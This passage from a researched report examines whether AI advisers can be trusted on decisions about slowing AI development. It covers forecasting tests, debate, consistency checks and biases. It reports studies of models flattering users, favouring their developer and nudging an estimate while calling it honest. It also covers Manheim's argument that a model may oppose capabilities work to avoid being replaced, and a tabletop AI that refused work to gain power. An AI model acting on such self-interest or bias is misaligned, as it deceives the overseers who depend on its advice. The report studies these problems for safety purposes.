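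Good Judgment found a similar weakness in a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. One correct call is little evidence that superforecasters forecast better than the market, but an AI system that relies on market data is unlikely to notice when the market is wrong.

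However, the proposal doesn't require AI systems to beat superforecasters. Few executives or ministers have a tested forecasting record, and even before the summer results, Metaculus judged that bots forecast better than the general public. An AI adviser as good as a superforecaster would probably improve on the forecasts many leaders now use, provided its skill extended to the questions they face.

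### Forecasting the effects of a decision

Leaders often need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the chance that a rival takes the lead if a company delays its model. About a year before Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems and found them significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters in November 2026. They were preparing a new test.

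Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead decision-makers. Suppose companies tend to delay a model when safety tests go badly. Disasters might then be more common after delays than after on-time releases, even if every delay made a disaster less likely. A board that read the forecast as advice would wrongly conclude that it shouldn't delay. The board needs a causal forecast, which estimates how the delay itself would change the risk.

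AI systems might do this by working through many combinations of circumstances, such as good and bad test results, with and without a delay. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human team but feasible for a machine. Alexander reports that at least one company already tries something similar. No study has shown how well it works.

In real life nobody can observe both what happened after a delay and what would have happened without it. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to measure the decision's true effect and compare it with the AI system's forecast. The experiment may show how much accuracy an AI system loses when it moves from ordinary forecasts to forecasts of a decision's effects,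 although real governments are much harder to predict than players of a computer game.

### Simulating scenarios and analysing public information

Leaders also want to know how a situation might unfold, which a single probability can't tell them. De Neufville thinks working out how to use forecasts may be harder than producing accurate ones. Decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it. AI systems can answer follow-up questions that would take a human team too long.

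One of the tools Forethought sketched in February 2026 would simulate scenarios. The user would describe a situation and a possible action, such as a government ordering its AI companies to wait six months. The system would fill in missing details with the user's help and identify the main actors. At each time step, language models would decide what each actor does, and another model, the "game master", would decide what effect those choices have. After hundreds of runs, the system would report how often each outcome occurred and which moments made the most difference.

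Forethought thinks a basic simulator is well within reach and could be useful even without strong evidence of accuracy, because scenario planning has always helped broaden people's thinking. But users may mistake the results for measurements. If a rival catches up in 300 of 500 runs, the simulator will report 60 per cent. If the game master overestimates how quickly laboratories can copy one another, that error affects every run, and adding more runs won't correct it. Forethought suggests testing such systems on historical situations and comparing them with expert judgement, though it doesn't think either would prove that a simulator had captured how events really work.

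Another of Forethought's tools would analyse public information as investigative journalists and intelligence analysts do. It would keep a database of facts and earlier conclusions about people and organisations. When a news story appeared, the system would compare it with the database and give the user a short list of likely motives and explanations. If an AI company announced a delay "for safety reasons", for instance, the system might list bad test results, a shortage of chips or a disappointing model, with the evidence for each.

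Forethought thinks language models are reasonably good at producing explanations like these, but that it is much harder to know which one is right. The facts needed to tell are often private, especially when the stakes are high. For example, a laboratory's results with an unreleased model may never be published. Companies that know they are being monitored with such tools would also have more reason to choose carefully what they reveal. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would still do more good than harm, but it isn't confident.

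These sketches describe what could be built and contain no measurements of quality, so they are much weaker evidence than the forecasting results. But some of the output could be scored in the same way. If the system's explanation for the delay is a chip shortage, it should also be able to predict whether the company will buy more chips within six months. A good record on such predictions would give users some reason to trust the system's explanations.

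### From the next few months to the unprecedented

Most of the forecasts behind these results concern the near future. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those settled so far are short-term. In another comparison with human experts, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the average time between a forecast and its outcome was 38 days. A leader deciding whether to slow AI development needs to look years ahead, at events that may have no close precedent.

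Human forecasts of long-term risk have the same limitation. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast dangers to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025. This result gives little guidance on which group to believe about the questions that are still open.

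AI progress may be unusually hard to forecast. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it then did so. Events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, and some experts told Alexander that they saw no general problem. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 and found one clear miss, on a test of hacking skill called Cybench. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, probably in part because some forecasters hadn't simply extended the existing trend.

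If AI forecasters do underestimate AI progress, one cause could be that they expect too little change in general. Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to things staying as they are, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for questions about elections and petrol prices, and about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved to "no". It may work less well for recursive self-improvement, which people fear because it might make the world change very quickly.

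Base rates offer little help either, because AI systems have never fully taken over their own development. A forecaster who treated that step as another software release would conclude from thousands of past releases that the risk of catastrophe was tiny, while one who compared it to the arrival of a more capable species would be far more worried. Forethought notes that base rates help least with some of the most important questions, and that language models often fail to identify when a question falls outside their knowledge.

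## How can anyone check advice about events that have never happened?

AI systems have matched the best human forecasters on questions that were soon settled. Advice about whether to delay the next generation of AI models is much harder to score. Recipients have to judge it indirectly, for example by looking at the adviser's record on other questions or by having two AI systems debate it. These methods can expose some bad advisers, but none can confirm that a particular piece of advice is right.

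### Why strategy is harder to check than code

If a company delays a model on an AI adviser's advice and nothing terrible happens, the adviser may have prevented a disaster, or the model may have been safe all along. Medical researchers can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who didn't, but nobody can compare this world with one in which the company didn't delay the model.

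Advice can also change what it predicts. If the adviser warns that a new model will help criminals break into banks, the banks may improve their defences, and the warning will then look like a false alarm.

Human experts can't easily settle whether such advice is good. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected experts' predictions and waited, and the specialists did barely better than chance. AI safety researchers also disagree strongly about what to do, so an adviser that agrees with some of them will contradict others.

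Code and mathematics are much easier to check than advice about events that have never happened. A programmer can test a piece of code in seconds, and software can check every step of a formal proof. Developers use such checks to train AI systems. A system attempts a problem many times, software marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Wei Dai argues that AI therefore improves more slowly at philosophy and long-term strategy, which are harder to check. According to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, Dai thinks AI abilities are even more skewed towards short, easily checked tasks than human abilities are. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* points out that parts of science have the same problem, since it can take decades or centuries to verify a theory.

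If Dai is right, developers may have AI systems that can carry out recursive self-improvement before they have any that can judge whether to start it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is more hopeful because developers can train AI systems to adjust their estimates by the right amount in response to many kinds of evidence, which might remove many human biases. It isn't yet clear how much of that skill would carry over to strategy.

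### What a track record can show

Suppose an AI forecaster has given well-calibrated answers to 500 questions about events within the following year. It now estimates a 15 per cent chance that the next generation of AI models will cause a catastrophe. A company's board wants to know how much the forecaster's record supports that estimate.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the small number of comparable forecasts. Suppose the forecaster gave 15 per cent on 40 of the 500 questions, and 6 of those 40 events happened, which is exactly 15 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 29 per cent. Ten times as many questions would narrow the range to about 12 to 19 per cent.

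A bigger problem is that calibration is an average, so a forecaster can have an excellent record and still be badly wrong about the kind of event that matters most. More questions of the same kind would not solve this. Suppose only 10 of the 500 questions were about unprecedented events, and the forecaster gave each a 15 per cent chance when the real chance was 45 per cent. About three more of those 10 events would happen than it forecast. Nobody would notice, because luck alone typically moves the total for 500 questions like these by eight or nine.

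The board therefore has to judge for itself how likely the forecaster's skill is to carry over to unprecedented events. It accepts the 15 per cent if the skill carries over, and otherwise keeps its own estimate of, say, 2 per cent.

| Chance that the skill carries over | Board's combined estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 13.7% |

The board can learn little from the record about which row to choose. A forecaster whose skill carries over to events that have never happened could have exactly the same results on ordinary questions as one whose skill does not. A good record across many unrelated subjects is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that the skill has carried over from one subject to another before.

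Waiting to see what happens won't quickly show which forecast is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe from each generation of models at 15 per cent, and a rival puts it at 1 per cent. If a generation passes without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the rival by a factor of only 1.16, because the rival gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance and the first forecaster gave it 85 per cent. It would take about 20 such generations to favour the rival by 20 to 1. If the risk really were 15 per cent each time, the chance of getting that far without a catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

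### Testing on the past

Backtesting can build a long-range record without waiting. Researchers ask an AI system to forecast past events using only what people knew at the time. But modern language models have been trained on text about the outcomes, so a model that "predicts" the 2008 financial crisis may be repeating its training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later information doesn't work, because language models can't reliably tell whether a piece of information was already known at the chosen date.

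Outcomes can leak in other ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a date-restricted web search that still returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of what happened on 6 January 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If researchers write questions from later news reports, they will write fewer about companies that have since closed, so a question about a company's results suggests that it survived.

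A cleaner method is to train a model from scratch on old text alone. Lukas Finnveden suggested in a 2024 Forethought piece that highly capable models trained this way would let developers test and improve long-range forecasting. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. The wording was more improbable for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the measure levelled off. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's output treats a second world war as unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* objects that the talkie announcement makes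 claims about forecasting without giving researchers what they need to reproduce the experiment.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a similar model, TypewriterLM, and asked several models trained on old text about 1,744 historical events. A model passed if it gave the right year and some correct information beyond the question. One version of TypewriterLM passed on only 0.1 per cent of the events after its 1913 cutoff, so little later text had leaked into its training data. The researchers traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serial publications that libraries had catalogued under the year each series began. But the same version passed on only 6.2 per cent of the events before 1913. Talkie, which is larger, passed on 34.5 per cent of the events before its own cutoff.

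Models this weak are poor substitutes for a modern adviser, but models with later cutoffs come closer. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series of models, with a new cutoff every month from 2013 to 2024, that approached the performance of leading open models of similar size. However, the most recent models can be tested only on events from the last couple of years.

Backtests are better for comparing ways of reasoning than for certifying a particular adviser. Greenblatt points out that developers can control what an AI system has seen and find out what each forecasting strategy would have predicted, which they can't do with people. But there is only one history to test on. Even a thousand questions about the years from 1914 to 1950 would not be independent tests, because a model that failed to foresee the First World War would get many of the later ones wrong too. Backtests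 also can't include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

### Looking for contradictions

Some errors show up before anything happens. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives the example of two questions about the US Senate in 2035. The chance that women will hold more than half the seats and the chance that they will hold half or fewer must add up to 100 per cent. Another check uses conditional forecasts:

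P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B)

Suppose an adviser gives a 40 per cent chance that a rival will release a certain model next year, and a 50 per cent chance of disaster if it does. The chance of both must then be 20 per cent. If the adviser puts that chance at 10 per cent, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) runs ten checks of this kind on forecasters built from eight language models. It measures how much a bettor could win for certain by exploiting the contradictions in their forecasts. For example, a forecaster that gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. A bettor who sells it a ticket on each candidate collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so the bettor gains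 at least 20 cents whoever wins.

OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, often gave inconsistent probabilities for an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100 per cent. On 58 per cent of the questions from forecasting platforms, its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50 per cent to the event and 60 per cent to its opposite.

More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. On those questions, inconsistency on the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 (out of a maximum of 1) with the Brier score, which is higher when forecasts are less accurate. But the result depended on the check and the questions. On questions drawn from news articles, the correlation for the check on opposites was −0.36, so forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

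Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrected some of its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it corrected for, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything would pass several of the checks. Contradictions are therefore a good reason to doubt an adviser, but their absence is weak evidence that the adviser is right, especially if its developer trained it to pass the checks. One adviser could put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent and another at 1 per cent without either contradicting itself. Paleka and colleagues also prepared 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which should show whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate several years ahead.

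### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The researchers who proposed this in 2018 hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, people could judge questions that are too hard for them to answer alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested whether debate helps people correct their judgments, in experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Another group heard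 from a single AI consultant that argued for either the true statement or the false one.

| What the judges had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote that gave confident judges more weight | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after a debate were larger than chance would easily explain. But individual judges only went from worse than a coin toss to somewhat better, and they were still wrong 42 per cent of the time. Very confident judgements after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, found a smaller improvement, with debate raising accuracy by 6.9 per cent and a single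 consultant lowering it by 1.3 per cent.

These comparisons make debate look better than it should, because a consultant that argues for a randomly chosen side is a bad adviser. A better test would compare debate with asking a good AI model for its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra help gave judges no overall advantage over openly consulting the model. It also notes that no known published test had shown a method of this kind beating open consultation with a leading model.

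Checking advice may also get harder as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which weaker overseers tried to supervise stronger AI systems in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the gap grew.

Researchers could score all these experiments because they already knew the answers. For many strategic questions, nobody knows the answer, not even the debaters. If both debaters wrongly assume that a rival could copy a new model within months, the judge will never hear anyone challenge that assumption.

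### Spot checks and second opinions

Finnveden suggests that people could learn to distrust an AI system's bare assertions but believe an argument it has broken into steps, if they check a sample of the steps. Suppose the forecaster reaches its 15 per cent by multiplying three estimates: a 50 per cent chance that the new model can do AI research unaided, a 60 per cent chance that tests then fail to reveal dangerous aims, and a 50 per cent chance that this leads to catastrophe. Experts can test the model's research ability, and they can plant faults in other models to see how often the tests find them.

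The chance that undetected aims lead to catastrophe is much harder to test. If it could be from 5 to 90 per cent, the overall risk could be from 1.5 to 27 per cent. The breakdown still helps, because people who disagree about the total can see which estimate they disagree about. But spot checks can easily miss an error. If one step in a 40-step argument is wrong, checking ten steps at random will find it only a quarter of the time.

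Finnveden proposes another check, in which groups with different political loyalties train their own truth-seeking AI systems and see whether the answers converge. Agreement is stronger evidence when the systems' errors are more independent. Suppose a board thinks a delay is as likely to be right as wrong, and then five advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, all recommend it. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 69 to 1. If they all make the same errors, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as with one adviser.

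Today's language models are far from independent because, as Levine and colleagues point out, they all learned directly or indirectly from the web. Some variety still seems to help. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, panels that mixed different models and personas improved from 58 to 64 per cent, while panels made of copies of one model did not improve.

If rival companies' systems agree, it is less likely that one company has tilted the answer. They could still all share the same mistake.

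### Testing an adviser before relying on it

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers write a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. Early on, a developer could argue that its system is too weak to cause one, or that safeguards would prevent one. For stronger systems, it could argue that the system reliably behaves as intended. Eventually systems might become too complex for people to assess, and developers would rely on "credible AI advisors" to judge whether other systems are safe. Developers would have to show that these advisors can judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers, and consistently do so.

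Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes how developers might test for this, once they have separately ruled out scheming. They could choose a field that people understand well, such as string theory, remove the later results from the system's training data, and see how much progress it makes from a confused starting point. They could give it trial projects, or problems that researchers have solved but never published, so it can't have read the answers. They could also ask a system that had never trained on forecasting to forecast as well as it could with large resources. A good adviser would work out how to do the task properly, for instance by training a copy of itself to forecast.

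Human graders may judge open-ended work badly, and an AI system might learn to please them instead of doing the work well. To detect this, Greenblatt suggests training systems with weaker oversight and evaluating them with better oversight. For example, developers could train a system on the verdicts of graders who spend ten minutes on each report, then have experts spend a week checking a sample. If the experts rate the reports much lower than the graders did, the system has probably learned to exploit hurried grading. Developers could repeat the experiment with better graders and longer tasks to estimate how the system would behave on work that nobody can check.

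Greenblatt expects these tests to provide useful evidence but not high assurance. In some fields, checking a project that would take people several years could take many months or years. He thinks testing would be "a huge mess" if developers had only a few months for it. He also thinks good strategic decisions are harder to test with historical examples than research is, and suggests that people could keep making those decisions for a while if testing were the only remaining obstacle to handing them to AI. That would be a problem for anyone hoping that AI advice will bring about a slowdown, because they most want its help with strategy.

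However, a warning may need less proof than a reassurance. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe. A board with that limit would need to trust an adviser a great deal before the adviser's reassurance could justify a release. But if the board sees only a 2 per cent chance that the forecaster's estimate of 15 per cent is right, and otherwise sees no risk, its overall estimate is still 0.3 per cent, three times the limit. A strict limit can therefore make even doubtful advice a good enough reason to wait. The same arithmetic could let almost any alarming claim stop a project, and a board that realised this might relax the limit or stop asking for advice.

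## What do AI advisers recommend today, and what could bias them?

A biased adviser does less harm if its users know how it is biased. In simulated crises, language models have often recommended threats and force, though small changes to the question can reverse their advice. Most models put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 10 per cent, but whether they favour a pause seems to depend on how the question is worded. Researchers have also found that some models favour the company that made them, often without telling the user.

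### Advice in simulated crises

Like states in a military crisis, developers racing to build advanced AI fear falling behind and have to guess what their rivals will do. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of a language model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three situations, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

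All five models escalated at first, and all built up their armed forces. In the scenario where no one had attacked, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took nuclear action, but about 7 per cent of the actions taken by a version of GPT-4 without safety training were nuclear.

A year later, Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent when they told it to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, and by 48 per cent when they made its output less random. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But telling a model to think about de-escalation also hints at which answer is wanted. A minister who told an AI adviser to consider the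 case for restraint would probably hear more of that case, whether or not restraint was wise.

Newer models have not become reliably more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

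GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. If time pressure caused the difference, an adviser might recommend much bolder action to a company that says a rival will overtake it by June than to one that gives no date.

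Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, cast nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt described a leadership that expected to win and left out ethics, so a launch was always the winning move. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of 30 English runs but 17 per cent of 30 Japanese runs. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch at least 83 per cent of the time in every language and situation.

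The language Claude reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the prompt. In a situation where the country was already winning, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, with the prompt in English both times.

The largest of these experiments used less loaded questions. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended using them less than 2 per cent of the time.

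The models' answers were inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once could easily mistake a chance answer for the answer the model usually gives.

Some scenarios were about whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement, which is closer to the decision to join an AI slowdown. GLM advised against cooperating in 72 per cent of answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69 per cent, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 favoured cooperating slightly more often than not. These figures may overstate the models' opposition to agreements. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms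 control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

Better reasoning may not make the advice safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and others in which 12 models sometimes took catastrophic actions in simulations, and enhanced reasoning did not reduce the risk. Simulations like these mainly show that a model's advice can depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the language it reasons in. They can't show that a recommendation was wrong, since nobody knows the right answer.

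### What current models say about slowing down

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) surveyed 241 models in November 2026 on the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the models gave between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. In 88 per cent of the models' answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent to the same question, but the middle nine-tenths of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

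More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7 per cent among the cheapest models to 13 per cent among the most expensive. Greater capability could lead models to identify more danger, but Kauk doubts that any of the answers are independent judgements. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models may largely be repeating an average of what people have written. A leader who consulted several of them could believe there is a consensus that human experts have never reached.

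Kauk used only one wording and did not ask what anyone should do. Informal polls on the website of Opper, an AI company, address that question more directly. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 50 models* asked how high the risk of catastrophe would have to be before a worldwide pause was better than carrying on. Of the 47 models that voted, 46 chose a threshold of 10 per cent or lower. Combined with the typical risk estimate of 10 per cent, this suggests that most models should favour a pause now.

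Yet in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models*, all six models voted to race but slow down moderately and "burn lead", which means spending an advantage over rivals on safety work, rather than pause for ten years. The two results may be compatible, because the first poll assumed that the whole world would stop, while the second offered choices about racing a rival and mentioned benefits such as curing diseases.

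Another pair of polls asked models to imagine being an early human-level AI that has calculated a 1 per cent risk of disaster. In one version, where sceptical humans tell the AI to carry on, Opper recorded 48 of 49 votes for stopping permanently. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 voted to continue. Claude answered that a permanent halt would deprive civilisation of benefits in medicine, energy and science. One vote per model is weak evidence, since models in the nuclear experiments often changed their answers, but the polls give no sign that today's models hold a firm view on slowing down.

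### Telling leaders what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In March 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders published a video in which he questioned Claude about AI and privacy. IBTimes UK reported that Claude reversed its position after Sanders pushed back on its first answer. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) argued that the video showed a chatbot agreeing with the person talking to it rather than revealing secrets.

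One conversation proves little, because a good adviser should also change its mind when it hears a good argument. A fairer test would be to ask a model the same question many times, with half the users saying they favour a pause and half saying they oppose one.

Sycophancy would push leaders in different directions, depending on what they already believed. A sycophantic adviser would tell an executive who wanted to launch that launching was reasonable, and a worried official that the worry was justified. Both would become more confident without learning anything. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber compares a good adviser to a doctor, who puts the patient's health above the patient's wishes and also has duties to the public.

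### Favouring the developer, and AI in general

AI companies make money from products that an honest adviser might warn against. Goldhaber expects these companies to have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems express about AI development. They could do this without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, if staff who rate answers find warnings about AI preachy or alarmist, training will make those warnings rarer.

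Developers have not removed such warnings altogether, since Kauk got answers from 33 developers' models that AI might end human control. But a model that warns about AI in general can still be biased in favor of its developer. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

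Some models may have taken this as a question about the company's own prospects. To rule that out, Betley and colleagues also showed models a tweet that criticised language models and tagged an AI company, then asked whether any company would reach human-level AI using language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more optimistic when the tweet tagged Anthropic. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results don't give a fair ranking of developers. They say the biases are often small.

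Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always expose the bias. In another test, a user asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered that to 36 million, repeatedly calling its estimates honest. By contrast, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba openly aimed for a number that would trigger the donation.

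Models may also favour AI as a whole. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that when AI appeared among a model's suggestions for investments, studies, careers or start-ups, the model usually ranked it first. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent, with every other detail of the job unchanged. Estimating salaries is very different from advising on national strategy, but an adviser that overrated AI's benefits in the same way would overstate the benefits lost through delay.

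### Political slant and training data

AI advisers can be biased without anyone intending it. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models they tested may have escalated because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they de-escalate. Training data could similarly bias advice about AI if most texts about AI competition with China describe it as a race.

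Models also treat countries differently. In the experiments by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of crisis answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The researchers don't call this a bias, because states have different nuclear policies, so the right advice may differ too. They also cite a separate evaluation, based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. A Chinese official who knew of such results would have a reason to ignore an American AI adviser's case for a joint slowdown, even if it was sound.

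### An adviser with something to lose

A misaligned adviser could tilt its advice to serve its own aims. Payne's games show that models can plan deception. When stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. The rules allowed bluffing, so this doesn't show that Claude would deceive the people it advises.

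The researcher David Manheim argues in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that a misaligned system may not want AI development to go faster. In recursive self-improvement, he says, models build their own replacements rather than improve themselves, and the company will use the new models instead of them. The company will try to give each new model the aims it wants and will probably fail, so the successor is unlikely to share the current model's aims. A model that cares about its own survival, or about anything its successor might not value, therefore has a reason to oppose the work.

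Manheim accepts that the argument may change nothing, because today's systems have little autonomy and companies can train refusals away. Commenters on the essay added that a model might reason, as companies do, that a rival's AI will go ahead anyway. They also suggested that a model might find ways to make itself more capable while keeping its own aims. It would then have an interest in continuing development under its own direction rather than slowing it down.

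One commenter described a tabletop exercise in which the American AI refused to work on new capabilities until the AI companies put people it trusted in charge. A human presumably played the AI, so the exercise isn't evidence of what real systems would do, but it illustrates how a system could gain power by refusing to work.

Even if a self-interested model were right to advise stopping, it might have given the same advice had going ahead been safe. Suppose a company's board thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the next model is too dangerous to build, and knows how often each of three advisers would give a warning. The table uses invented numbers to show how the board should change its estimate.

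| Adviser | Warns if the project is too dangerous | Warns if it is safe enough | Board's estimate after a warning | Board's estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake in the answer | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| Wants to avoid being replaced | 100% | 90% | 32% | 0% |
| Favours its developer | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |

The board learns almost nothing from a warning by the adviser biased towards avoiding its own replacement. A warning from the adviser biased towards its developer is the most convincing of the three because it goes against that bias, but the board can take little reassurance if that adviser gives no warning. In practice the board wouldn't know these percentages, and it might not know which kind of adviser it had.

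A biased adviser can still give reasons that others can check. If it says that a safety test misses a certain kind of deception, engineers can find out whether that is true, whatever the adviser's motive. Broader judgements, such as whether people will be able to control AI models two generations from now, are much harder to separate from the adviser's motives.

### Measuring and reducing the bias

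The most direct way to find a bias is to change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. For example, an auditor could ask an adviser hundreds of times whether a company should delay a risky model, changing only the company's name. Betley and colleagues use a formula to estimate how many answers the bias has altered:

biased share = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that favour the adviser's own developer when the question names it, and *q* is the share that are equally favourable to another company when the question names that company instead. If *p* is 70 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent, the bias altered about 40 per cent of the answers.

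This test works only for details that an auditor can vary. If an adviser overrates AI in general, it will give the same biased answer whichever company the question names. The auditor could compare AI with another technology, but the right advice might differ between the two.

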